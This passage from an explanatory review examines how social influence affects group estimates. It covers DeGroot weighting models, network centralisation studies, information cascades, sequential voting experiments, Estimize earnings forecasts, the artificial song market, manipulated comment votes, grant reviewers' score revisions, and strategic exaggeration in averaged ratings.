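Becker and colleagues found a gain where the Zurich experiment found none, but the two results may still be consistent. Becker's simulations, based on the Zurich data, suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. The same could be true of Jayles and colleagues' groups without experts, since a gain of 6 to 10 per cent is easy to miss when people's guesses differ by factors of ten or more.

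Small samples can't explain why King's result differs from Becker and colleagues', because an error of 47 per cent can't be a small improvement that went undetected. The difference may come from when participants saw other people's answers. Becker and colleagues' participants made an estimate before they saw anyone else's, so those who knew something already had an answer to stick to. King's participants saw the earlier guess before making their own. The crowds that did worse in Simoiu and colleagues' large test had also seen the consensus before they answered. None of these experiments asked the same questions in both orders, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

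## Why does influence help some groups and harm others?

Influence shifts a group's average only if some members change their opinions more than others, or if some members' opinions carry more weight. Whether the shift makes the average more accurate depends on which side of the average the truth lies.

### The DeGroot model

Most explanations start from a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, and that the psychologist John French had outlined earlier. Each person makes an estimate, looks at other people's, and then replaces their own with a weighted average of them all:

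new estimate of person *i* = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ × old estimate of person *j*

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. The sum runs over everyone in the group, including person *i*, and each person's weights add up to one. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) point out in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that this formula is flexible. Someone who ignores the others gives themselves a weight of one, and someone who copies a neighbour gives that neighbour a weight of one.

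If people keep revising in this way, and everyone can affect everyone else at least indirectly, the group usually ends up agreeing on one figure. That figure is a weighted average of the first estimates, and each person's share of the weight measures their influence. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues calculated these shares for simple networks in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020). If 40 people stand in a ring and each weights themselves and their two neighbours equally, all 40 have the same influence and the group settles on the simple average. Suppose instead that they form a star, where the person in the centre weights everyone equally and each of the others splits their weight equally between themselves and the centre. The centre's share is then about a third, and everyone else's is below 2 per cent.

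### Members who hold still

In the earlier example, the five estimates were 98, 130, 140, 70 and 152, and the true value was 100. If the member who estimated 98 keeps that estimate while the others move theirs halfway to the mean, the mean falls from 118 to 116, closer to the true value.

In the DeGroot model, each person who revises their estimate gives a weight of 0.6 to their own and 0.1 to each of the others, while the member at 98 gives a weight of one to their own. Averaged over the five people, the estimate of 98 has a weight of 0.28 in the new mean and each other estimate has 0.18. The member at 98 gains influence by not moving, because the others respond to this member and the member doesn't respond to them. If the weights stay the same in every round, the mean falls to 114.2 after two rounds and 111.1 after four.

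There is a simple rule for any group whose members look at its mean. If each member moves a share *s* of the way from their estimate *x* to the mean, then

change in the mean = −Cov(*s*, *x*)

where Cov is the covariance across the members. The mean falls if people with high estimates move more readily than people with low ones, and rises if they move less readily. It stays put if readiness to move has nothing to do with the estimates.

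This formula doesn't take accuracy into account. If the member at 70 keeps their estimate instead, the mean falls to 113.2, a bigger improvement than the member at 98 produced, even though 70 is much further from the truth. But after enough rounds the group would pass 100 and approach 70, ending up 30 off instead of 18. If the member at 152 keeps their estimate, the mean rises to 121.4 after one round and eventually approaches 152.

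Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, proved when influence makes a group's average more accurate. They assume that members' first estimates are independent and correct on average, but that some members' estimates vary more than others'. If member *i* has variance σᵢ² and a share *x*ᵢ of the influence, the group of *n* people gains when

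Σ *x*ᵢ²σᵢ² < (1/*n*²) Σ σᵢ²

The group's average is most accurate when each member has influence in proportion to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of that member's errors. Suppose two members have variances of 1 and 2. With equal influence, their average has a variance of 0.75. Giving the more accurate member two-thirds of the influence lowers the variance to 0.67, but giving that member more than five-sixths raises it above 0.75. If all the members are equally accurate, unequal influence can only make the average less accurate.

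So when people are otherwise equally influential, a group tends to become more accurate if its more accurate members yield less, and less accurate if they yield more. In less equal networks, the group may not gain even if those members yield less, because an ignorant member in a central position can outweigh several stubborn and accurate ones. The proof also assumes that the group has no shared bias, so it covers only the error that averaging already reduces.

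Accurate people often revise their estimates less than others do. Tian and colleagues trace this observation to early studies of the Delphi method, in which the "holdouts" who kept their estimates were more accurate than the "swingers" who changed them. Becker, Brackbill and Centola saw the same pattern in their networks, and *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports that clinicians with less accurate diagnostic assessments revised them more. Kao and colleagues, however, found no such link when people estimated the number of objects in jars. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the more accurate members revised less in some groups, which improved, and more in others, which got worse.

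### Members who carry more weight

Suppose everyone moves halfway towards the member at 152, perhaps because that person is the boss. The estimates become 125, 141, 146, 111 and 152, and the mean rises to 135. The original estimate of 152 now has a weight of 0.6 in the mean, and each of the other original estimates has a weight of 0.1. The collective error grows from 324 to 1,225. If the group had moved halfway towards the member at 98 instead, the mean would have been 108 and the collective error 64.

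If each of the five is equally likely to be the leader, the possible means are 108, 124, 129, 94 and 135. These average 118, so choosing a leader at random doesn't shift the mean in either direction over many trials. But it makes the mean less reliable. The mean ends up closer to the truth in two of the five cases, and the expected collective error rises from 324 to 548.4.

This suggests that groups should avoid unequal influence unless they know who their good judges are. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that this advice is wrong for many real crowds because it doesn't account for how the first estimates are distributed.

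### How the first estimates are spread

Almaatouq and colleagues describe unequal influence with a single number, ω, which runs from 0 (everyone is equal) to 1 (one person decides):

group's estimate = ω × central member's estimate + (1 − ω) × simple average

The researchers pick the central member at random, then ask how often that member's estimate is closer to the truth than the simple average.

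Suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 80 and one says 1,300. The simple average is 202. If ω is one-third, which is about right for a large star network, putting someone who said 80 in the centre lowers the group's estimate to about 161. This happens nine times out of ten, because nine of the ten members said 80.

If the truth were 400 instead, the same crowd's average of 202 would be too low, and an ordinary central member would pull it further down nine times out of ten. In the researchers' simulations, a central member usually helped if the crowd overestimated or its guesses were widely spread, and usually did harm if the crowd underestimated and its guesses were close together.

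This comparison counts how often the group improves but ignores by how much. In the tenth case, the person who said 1,300 is in the centre and the group's estimate jumps to 568. With a true value of 100, the expected squared error is about 25,300 with a central member and 10,404 without one. For independent guesses from the same distribution, a randomly placed central member can never reduce the expected squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how a group measures its losses, and that combining people's first guesses may be a free alternative. In this example, the median guess of 80 has a squared error of only 400. The argument is therefore better evidence that the simple average handles skewed guesses badly than that having a leader helps.

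The researchers tested their theory on data from four experiments, including the one in Zurich. An early version of the paper, by Almaatouq, Rahimian and Alhajri (2020), covered 4,002 people in 131 groups who worked on 57 estimation tasks. For each task, the researchers repeatedly sampled people's actual first guesses and calculated how often a group with a central member would beat the simple average. If this happened more than half the time, groups whose members communicated had smaller errors than groups whose members did not. If it happened less than half the time, the communicating groups had larger errors.

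Nobody can calculate that measure without knowing the answer, so the published version uses another, *R*, which compares how well a bell curve fits the guesses with how well one fits their logarithms. *R* is close to 1 if the logarithms fit much better, meaning that the guesses are skewed, and close to 0 if the guesses fit much better. This version leaves out tasks on which people could give negative answers, so it covers 2,885 people, 99 groups and 54 tasks. The effect still reversed, with communication reducing the error when *R* was above 0.5 and increasing it when *R* was below 0.5.

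A group can calculate *R* before anyone speaks, which makes it more useful than the earlier measure. But *R* depends only on the shape of the guesses, so the crowd in the example has the same *R* whether the truth is 100 or 400. Yet a central member usually helps in one case and harms in the other. *R* can predict whether influence will help only if the averages of skewed crowds are usually too high, as they were in Zurich.

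The reanalysis is also weaker evidence about centralisation than it appears. It classifies every group whose members communicated as centralised and every other group as decentralised, on the grounds that any contact gives some people more influence than others. Even networks in which everyone had four neighbours count as centralised. So it shows when contact of any kind helps, but it doesn't compare equal networks with star networks.

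### A model of the Zurich result

The simulation by Mavrodiev and colleagues also showed that the starting point matters, even though nobody in it has special influence. Each person's estimate *x* changes over time according to

d*x*/d*t* = α(mean − *x*) + β(first estimate − *x*) + a small random term

α is the strength of social influence, and β is the strength of the person's conviction. In the DeGroot model, people eventually lose their attachment to their first estimates, but here conviction keeps pulling them back. Apart from the random term, everyone's estimate settles a fixed fraction, α/(α + β), of the way from their first estimate to the mean.

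Since α and β are the same for everyone, how readily people move does not depend on their estimates, and the arithmetic mean stays the same. Influence changes the group's answer in this model only because the researchers, like the Zurich team, measure that answer by the geometric mean. The geometric mean is below the arithmetic mean when people disagree, and rises towards it as they converge. If the five people in the example move halfway to their arithmetic mean, that mean stays at 118, but their geometric mean rises from 113.7 to 117.0. The rise moves it away from a true value of 100 and towards a true value of 120.

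From some starting points, the model reproduces two of the Zurich findings: diversity falls without the group becoming more accurate, and the truth ends up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. From other starting points, the estimates close in around the truth. This is why the researchers call the question of a single net effect "ill-defined", though one could still ask about the average effect of influence for a given kind of question.

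Conviction can help or harm too, because it preserves a good starting point and a bad one alike. Mavrodiev and colleagues suggest that a policymaker who knows roughly how wrong a crowd is could encourage discussion if it is far from the truth and encourage people to trust themselves if it is close. This advice should also depend on the direction of the error, because in the model a crowd that starts above the truth always gets worse, however far away it is.

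Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (*The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, 2020) later solved the equations analytically instead of simulating them. They found that the geometric mean rises further when people's first estimates are more varied. They also concluded that influence makes the outcome worse in most cases, but they examined only three starting points and didn't count how often real crowds resemble each one. People tend to underestimate large quantities, so many real crowds may start below the truth, where some influence helps.

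The researchers built the model to explain existing results and chose starting points that would produce them. They also assumed that people's willingness to move is unrelated to their accuracy, but in the Zurich data the two were related on at least some questions.

### Exchanging numbers and holding a discussion

When people exchange only numbers, they gain extra influence mainly by sticking to their own estimates. In a conversation, they can also gain it by talking a lot, arguing well or speaking first. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* models this as a process in which one person speaks at a time and each listener then moves partway towards the speaker's current estimate.

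Suppose each listener always moves halfway to the speaker's current estimate. If the member at 152 speaks first, the mean rises to 135 and the member at 98 moves to 125. If that member speaks next, the mean falls only to 130. If the member at 98 speaks first and the member at 152 second, the mean ends at 116.5. Changing the order in which the same two people speak changes the group's answer by 13.5.

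Becker and colleagues therefore treat a discussion as a network with one influential member, even if everybody can talk to everybody. If that member pulls the group only a modest distance, the group improves when the member's first estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance that the influential member is on that side equals the share of members who are, which they call φ. In the five-person example, only two estimates, 98 and 70, are on the same side of the mean of 118 as the truth, so φ is 0.4 and a discussion is more likely to harm the group than to help it.

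They first tried this on data from the same four experiments, then ran a new one with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 4,000 people on Mechanical Turk and put them in groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions, chosen to give a wide range of φ. Half the groups chatted online for three minutes. In the other half, members saw one another's estimates and revised their own over several rounds. The table shows how often the group's mean became more accurate.

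| | Earlier experiments | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, most members on the truth's side of the mean | 66% | 69% |
| Discussion, most members on the other side | 36% | 40% |
| Exchange of numbers, all trials | 61% | 45% |

The researchers had predicted that φ would matter more in groups that discussed than in groups that exchanged numbers, and it did. In the groups that exchanged numbers, having most members on the same side as the truth made no significant difference.

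The other prediction was that discussion would do better than numbers when φ was above a half and worse when it was below. The evidence for this is weak. In the new experiment, the advantage of discussion when φ was high could just about be chance (*p* = 0.06), and the advantage of numbers when φ was low could easily be chance (*p* = 0.82).

The explanation got mixed support. Discussions were significantly more likely to help if the person who sent the most messages had started on the same side of the mean as the truth, and talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. But the researchers couldn't confirm that φ mattered more in groups where a few people did most of the talking. They had expected not to be able to, because a proper test would have needed an impractically large sample.

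Like the measure in the early version of the reanalysis, φ depends on the true answer, so a committee can't calculate it before a meeting. It could only estimate φ from similar past questions whose answers it has since learned. A committee without such a record can collect everyone's first estimates and take the median. The median already lies on the majority's side of the mean, and it doesn't depend on who talks most.

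### Using resistance to improve the group's estimate

If people who stick to their estimates are often better informed, a group could give them more weight. Gabriel Madirolas and Gonzalo de Polavieja tried this with the Zurich data in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. They calculated how far each person moved towards the others' estimates on a logarithmic scale. Someone who says 100, sees 400 and then says 200 has moved halfway, giving a social weight of 0.5.

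They then removed people one at a time, starting with those who had the highest social weights, and took the geometric mean of the remaining people's first estimates. To check that a change wasn't just the result of using fewer people, they compared this mean with the geometric means of random subgroups of the same size. If the resisters' answer differed significantly from the whole crowd's, the method used the resisters' answer.

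The whole crowd estimated that 257 rapes were registered in Switzerland, the resisters estimated 624, and the true number was 639. For assaults, the crowd estimated 3,685 and the resisters 6,170, and the true number was 9,272. For population density, the main procedure identified no distinct group of resisters, but a second procedure, which grouped similar people together, gave estimates between 171 and 177, compared with 115 for the whole crowd and a true value of 184. The resisters were about a quarter of the participants under the main procedure and a tenth under the clustering one.

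The people who resisted influence were mostly different from one question to the next, with significant overlap only between the border question and the one on rapes. So if resistance reflects knowledge, that knowledge is specific to a subject. The method would then be useful to a group that has no track records or whose best members change with the topic.

Another possible explanation for the gains is that people who resist influence tend to have guessed high. The Zurich participants mostly guessed too low, so any method that picks out people with higher guesses will look accurate. Kao and colleagues found that people move more readily towards higher numbers than towards lower ones. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people give more weight to others' estimates when these are further from their own, and that in one condition they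 gave least weight to figures slightly below their own. People with high guesses may therefore have resisted because the group's figure was lower than theirs or close to it, whether or not they knew anything about the question. Testing questions where the crowd guesses too high would help separate the two explanations, because resisters who merely guess high would then do worse than the crowd.

### Predictions made before seeing the data

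Madirolas and de Polavieja estimated the average social weight from the questions on which participants saw all 12 estimates, then used it to predict what would happen when participants saw only the arithmetic mean. They predicted that the estimates would rise by about 0.4 of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale and that their spread would shrink by about a third. Both predictions were close to what happened. This test on separate data supports their account of how people revise their estimates. It doesn't test whether resisters are more accurate, because Madirolas and de Polavieja chose and scored the resisters using the same answers.

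*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* had people repeat very similar tasks many times, so that the researchers could predict individual revisions instead of only fitting a model to them. It also estimated how much these revisions vary unpredictably, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) propose an alternative to the DeGroot model in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*. They point out that if five people say 0 and five say 100, the average of 50 is nobody's opinion, and a person who wants to conform will probably choose 0 or 100. In their model, people tend to keep their own opinion or adopt one they have seen, and they prefer opinions with other opinions close by.

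They compared the models on an experiment in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other people's answers, and could then revise their own. They fitted each model to the odd-numbered rounds and tested it on about 10,000 revisions in the even-numbered ones. On their main measure, the conformity model did better in all five conditions, even when they left out people who hadn't changed their answers. The results were less clear on another measure. Because they also assumed that everyone in a condition gave the same relative weight to their own opinion, the result is stronger evidence against that version of the DeGroot model than against one in which the weight varies from person to person.

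In the five-person example, the estimates 130, 140 and 152 are close together, while 98 and 70 stand apart. If everyone weights all five estimates equally, the DeGroot model predicts that the mean stays at 118. If people copy the cluster, the mean moves towards 140 and away from the truth, even if nobody is stubborn, talkative or in charge.

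## What happens when people see earlier ratings and choices?

When people see earlier judgements before giving their own, the early judgements carry more weight in the average than the late ones. On questions with a right answer, individuals usually become more accurate, but the group's majority or average often becomes less accurate. On matters of taste, which have no right answer, experiments show that the result depends partly on who happened to judge first.

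Most estimation experiments collected a first answer from everyone before anyone saw the others' answers. But people who contribute to published averages have usually seen earlier answers. A diner sees a restaurant's 4.3 stars before adding her own rating, and an analyst knows what other analysts have forecast.

### How an information cascade forms

An information cascade begins when earlier people's choices outweigh whatever the next person knows, so everyone from then on makes the same choice. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the process in 1992.

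Suppose restaurants A and B are equally likely to be the better of the two. Each diner has a private tip that is right two times out of three. Diners choose one after another, seeing the earlier choices but not the tips behind them.

1. The first diner follows her tip, so everyone who sees her choice can work out what the tip was.
2. The second diner has two tips to go on, his own and hers. If they agree, he follows them. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced, and suppose that he then follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his tip.
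3. Suppose both chose A. Each tip for A doubles the odds that A is better, so the odds are four to one before the third diner considers her own tip. If it favours B, the odds fall to two to one, and A is still the better bet. She chooses A whatever her tip says.
4. The fourth diner knows this, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

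If a hundred people end up at A, their choices contain only as much information as two tips. Richardson (2025) describes a cascade as an apparent consensus of many independent opinions that comes from a few opinions spreading through a network.

In this example, two consecutive diners both get the right tip with probability 4/9 and both get the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split, and the next pair is in the same position as the first. The cascade settles on the worse restaurant 20 per cent of the time. A diner who joins it is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one who relies only on their own tip, so joining is sensible. But if 101 diners had chosen without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

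Cascades can also break easily. If a later diner has a tip favouring B, from a source that is right nine times out of ten, the odds become nine to four for B, however long the queue outside A. Long queues persist only if nobody has much better information than the people who started them, or if newcomers mistake the length of the queue for evidence.

### Voting in turn on questions with a right answer

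Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, compared groups whose members voted in turn, either seeing the earlier votes or not. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, such as which of two shapes was larger or when the French Revolution started.

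The researchers focused on the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. As the cascade model predicts, seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate and majorities less accurate. The table totals the majorities across the eight sessions, using figures from the paper's appendix.

| Questions | Correct majorities, earlier votes visible | Correct majorities, votes hidden |
|---|---|---|
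| 25 that most people got right alone | 160 of 200 | 179 of 200 |
| 5 that most people got wrong alone | 23 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| All 30 | 183 of 240 | 193 of 240 |

Over the whole set, the harm is 4 percentage points, compared with 10 on the easier questions. The overall figure avoids a bias in the other rows. Frey and van de Rijt sorted the questions by how well the independent voters had done, and only about a hundred people answered each question independently. A lucky sample could put a question in the easier group, making independent voting look better than it is on the easier questions and worse than it is on the hard ones. The overall figure still depends on the mix of questions, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly easier ones.

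In an online version with groups of 100, independent majorities were right on 9 per cent of the hard questions, and majorities of people who could see earlier votes were right on 30 per cent. Influence makes the outcome depend more on the first few voters, which helps when the crowd would otherwise have been reliably wrong. Frey and van de Rijt also suggest that a few early votes for the right answer may lead later voters to look at the question differently.

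Their model explains why some early mistakes disappear and others last. If *d* is the share of people who get a question wrong alone, *p* the share of earlier votes that were right and *s* the strength of influence, then

log odds that the next voter is right = ln((1 − *d*)/*d*) + *s*(2*p* − 1)

When *s* = 3, the average strength in the researchers' simulations, a group answering a question that 30 per cent of people get wrong alone ends up with about 98 per cent of votes right. Even if every vote so far has been wrong, about one voter in ten still gives the right answer, which is enough to overturn the wrong majority eventually. If 49 per cent of people get the question wrong alone, the group can settle at 93 per cent right or at 8 per cent right, depending on how the voting starts. The online groups of 100 behaved in roughly this way, eventually correcting early mistakes on easy questions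 but not wrong majorities on difficult ones.

People also followed the earlier votes more closely as the votes accumulated. Among the first 50 voters in a group of 100, the odds that the next person would be right roughly doubled when the share of correct votes so far rose from 50 to 80 per cent. Among the last 50, the odds tripled. Giving more weight to a larger number of votes is reasonable if the votes are independent. In a cascade, however, later votes add little information, so people follow the majority more closely even though it is hardly better informed.

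In groups of 15, people whose reward depended only on their own answers followed earlier votes less than people with a mixed reward. In the 2019 estimation experiment on self-serving incentives, individual rewards instead increased conformity. The effect of payment may therefore depend on whether people choose between two answers or estimate a number.

### Sequences that help

Voting in turn can sometimes help a group by correcting an error its members share. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that, in a laboratory simulation, juries that voted in turn reached more correct verdicts than juries that voted simultaneously. The simultaneous juries often acquitted when they should have convicted. Jurors who voted in turn were more willing to convict, and they used what they could infer from early votes.

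Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard (2020), in *The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads*, found something similar for estimates. They asked 6,196 people on Mechanical Turk to guess the number of dots in pictures containing 55, 148, 403 or 1,097. Some people saw no earlier guesses. Others saw the last one, three or nine guesses in their sequence, or the one, three or nine highest guesses so far.

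When people saw no earlier guesses, the median guess was too low for the fuller pictures. Seeing earlier guesses reduced this error, and when people saw the last nine, the median was statistically indistinguishable from the truth for every picture. Seeing the three or nine highest guesses pushed the median far too high, and this effect was worse for fuller pictures. A website that displays its most extreme ratings first could distort its average in the same way.

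These people saw earlier guesses before making their own, as King's visitors did when they guessed the number of sweets in a jar. King's crowds did much worse with this information, so the timing cannot be the whole explanation. The accuracy of the crowd's independent guesses may matter more. King's independent crowd was almost exactly right, so raising its estimate would not have helped, whereas the independent crowds guessed too low for the pictures with more dots. But Engelhardt and colleagues ran only one sequence for each combination of picture and information, so a few unusual early guesses could account for some of the differences.

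### Earnings forecasts with and without the consensus

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. It publishes the simple average of their forecasts as a consensus. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's records to see who had looked at the current consensus before forecasting. They then persuaded the company to run an experiment.

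A numerical estimate can reveal much more than a choice about what a person knows. Suppose five forecasters have equally reliable private estimates, and each sees the earlier forecasts. Each does best by publishing the average of all the private estimates so far. The second forecaster gives equal weight to her own estimate and the first forecast, the third gives one-third to his own and two-thirds to the second forecast, and so on. The fifth forecast is then as accurate as the average of five independent estimates.

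The consensus is less accurate than that fifth forecast because it averages all five forecasts. The first private estimate has a weight of 46 per cent in the consensus and the last has 4 per cent, so the consensus is only about as accurate as three independent estimates. With a hundred forecasters, it is about as accurate as 51 independent estimates. The later diners' tips are lost in a cascade, but here the last forecast still contains all the information, and the simple average gives the private estimates the wrong weights.

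The records from 2012 to 2015 fit this account. Individuals who had viewed the page made more accurate forecasts. But when Da and Huang averaged the viewers' and non-viewers' forecasts separately for each of 2,127 earnings announcements, the non-viewers' average was more accurate 59 per cent of the time. They used the diversity prediction theorem to attribute this reversal to the viewers' forecasts being less diverse.

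That comparison favours the non-viewers because their average usually included more people. Only about 36 per cent of the forecasts for a typical announcement came from people who had looked at the page. People may also be more likely to look at the page when they know little.

The experiment avoided both problems. In 2015, Estimize randomly selected companies and users, and hid other users' forecasts and the consensus of those forecasts from the selected users until they had made their own. They could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts, so they were not entirely independent. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by a different user who could see the full page. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements.

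Da and Huang report that the probability of this result by chance is below 0.0001, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence is therefore decent but far from overwhelming.

They also let blind users revise their forecasts after seeing everyone else's. In the pilot of 13 companies, the blind average beat the revised average for ten companies, did worse for two and tied for one. Most of the ten wins were by less than half a cent per share, while revising improved the consensus for the drug company Gilead by 2.9 cents. Across all 13 companies, the total error was almost exactly the same for the blind and revised averages.

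In November 2015, Estimize decided to hide other people's forecasts until a user had entered one. Before the experiments, its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's for 57 per cent of 1,641 companies. In the year after the change, it was more accurate for 64 per cent of them. The sample is large and the improvement is useful, but a comparison over time can't rule out changes in who was forecasting or in how well Wall Street did. Where more than 30 people had made forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could have been chance.

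Da and Huang also measured each user's influence by how often other users viewed their forecasts, giving more weight to views from widely viewed users. Influential users were no more accurate than others, but the final consensus tended to move towards their forecasts. If an influential user was too optimistic early on, later forecasts did not cancel the error. Overconfident users, who put too much weight on what they already believe, can therefore improve the consensus while making their own forecasts less accurate.

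### Songs in eight separate worlds

Researchers can test whether seeing other people's choices changes a song's popularity by letting the same songs compete many times, even though there is no official figure for a song's true quality as there is for a company's earnings.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

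In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others. Some difference between groups would arise by chance, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent listeners into random halves and compared the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

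Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the other, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. The researchers treat the column as a stronger social signal, but it also made popular songs easier to find, so some of the increase may come from visitors who started at the top.

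The researchers defined a song's quality as its popularity among the independent listeners. By that standard, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. They suggest this is why experts fail to predict hits. A record company could know exactly what each listener would choose alone and still not know which song would win, because that depends on who arrives early.

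The experiment showed that influence made the download counts a less reliable guide to what people would have chosen alone. It did not show that influence made the counts less accurate, because there was no correct answer to compare them with. A listener may enjoy a song more because other people like it, and then a count that includes influence describes her present taste better than one without it. But a chart is not the sum of separate verdicts, because the same audience would have produced a different chart in another world.

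### What one random vote can do

A comment on a news site may be highly rated because it is good or because an early up-vote encouraged others. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated these explanations by adding the early vote themselves. MIT News reports that they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a site much like Reddit.

An artificial up-vote on a comment made people 32 per cent more likely to rate it positively. Taylor (2013) adds in a summary on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the up-vote raised final scores by 25 per cent. An artificial down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because some people followed it and others up-voted the comment to correct it.

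If readers correct unfairly low votes but reinforce unfairly high ones, the errors do not cancel out and the average drifts upwards. A comment's score then depends partly on whether its first reader happened to be generous.

A vote can change later ratings by changing people's opinions or by changing who votes. The researchers followed the same users over time to check whether an up-vote mainly brought out people who usually vote positively, and found little evidence that it did. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of up-votes changed, so Taylor concludes that at least some people changed their opinions. Both up-votes and down-votes also drew more attention to a comment, so some of the extra votes came from people who would otherwise not have voted on it.

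### Reviewers who see other scores

Research grants fall between earnings and songs, because a project may eventually succeed or fail, but the panel must score it long before anyone knows. In *Conservatism Gets Funded*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) ran two field experiments within real funding competitions at a research university. The 369 reviewers assessed 97 projects, and the competitions awarded more than $250,000. After reviewers scored a proposal, the researchers showed them scores presented as other people's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower than their own. Reviewers could then change their score.

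Reviewers gave more weight to low scores than to equally distant high ones. Roberto reports that those who saw lower scores looked harder for a proposal's weaknesses, while those who saw neutral or higher scores wrote shorter comments and focused more on matters such as agreeing with the other reviewers.

The asymmetry puts divisive proposals at a disadvantage before the panel averages the scores. Suppose reviewers move halfway towards a lower score but only a quarter of the way towards a higher one. Two reviewers who give a proposal 8 and 4 would revise to 6 and 5, so its average would fall from 6 to 5.5. A proposal that both reviewers scored 6 would stay at 6 and win. Averaging independent scores can already discard an outstanding proposal, and sharing the scores first would add to the problem.

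The experiment measured changes in scores, not the projects' later success, so it doesn't show whether such changes make the panel's decisions worse. A low score may draw attention to a real flaw that the other reviewer had missed. The researchers interpret the changes to mean that reviewers worry more about funding a bad project than about rejecting a good one, and they think this helps explain why panels seem to avoid novel ideas.

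### Scores that people give to move the average

People may also report something other than what they believe because they know how the group will combine the answers, even if they have no selfish motive. Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, asked people to play partners in a venture capital firm and vote in secret on whether to invest. All the partners wanted the firm to do well, but they were less inclined to vote yes when the firm needed fewer yes votes to invest, as Malenko and colleagues' model of investment committees predicts. The experiment used yes-or-no votes, not averages, but the same applies to ratings, because a score partly reflects what the scorer expects the group to do with it.

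When members want different results, averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) modelled people who each send a number to a decision-maker who will act on the average. In the model, some people exaggerate and others exaggerate in the opposite direction to compensate.

Suppose four members of a panel think an application deserves 7 out of 10 and a fifth thinks it deserves 2. If all of them are honest, the average is 6. The fifth member can lower it to 5.6 by writing 0. If the others expect this, each can write 8.75 and raise the average to 7. The fifth member cannot go below 0 and now has no influence, so the average no longer reflects the disagreement, as the honest average of 6 did.

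Visible scores make it easier to shift the average by exaggerating one's own rating. A reviewer who thinks an application deserves 6, and sees that four others have given it 7, can make the average exactly 6 by writing 2. Without seeing those scores, the reviewer would have to guess what to write. The danger is greatest for small panels and new products, because one late vote can do little to a rating based on a thousand earlier ones.

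The median is less affected by this kind of exaggeration, which is one reason *Collective intelligence through aggregation* favours it over the average. Another remedy is to discard the highest and lowest scores and average the rest.

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, tested the effect of discarding extreme scores, using 29,383 scores that expert judges from different countries gave in real competitions. Judges gave significantly higher marks to competitors from their own country on panels that counted every score, but not on panels that discarded the extremes.

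Trimming the highest and lowest scores might change how judges behave. If four judges give a performance 7 and a compatriot of the performer gives it 10, the full average is 7.6, but the trimmed average is 7. The extra points don't raise the trimmed average, so a judge who cares about appearing fair has no reason to add them. Trimming protects less well against two friendly judges, since scores of 7, 7, 7, 10 and 10 still give a trimmed average of 8. It also discards a 10 from an impartial judge who saw something the other four missed.
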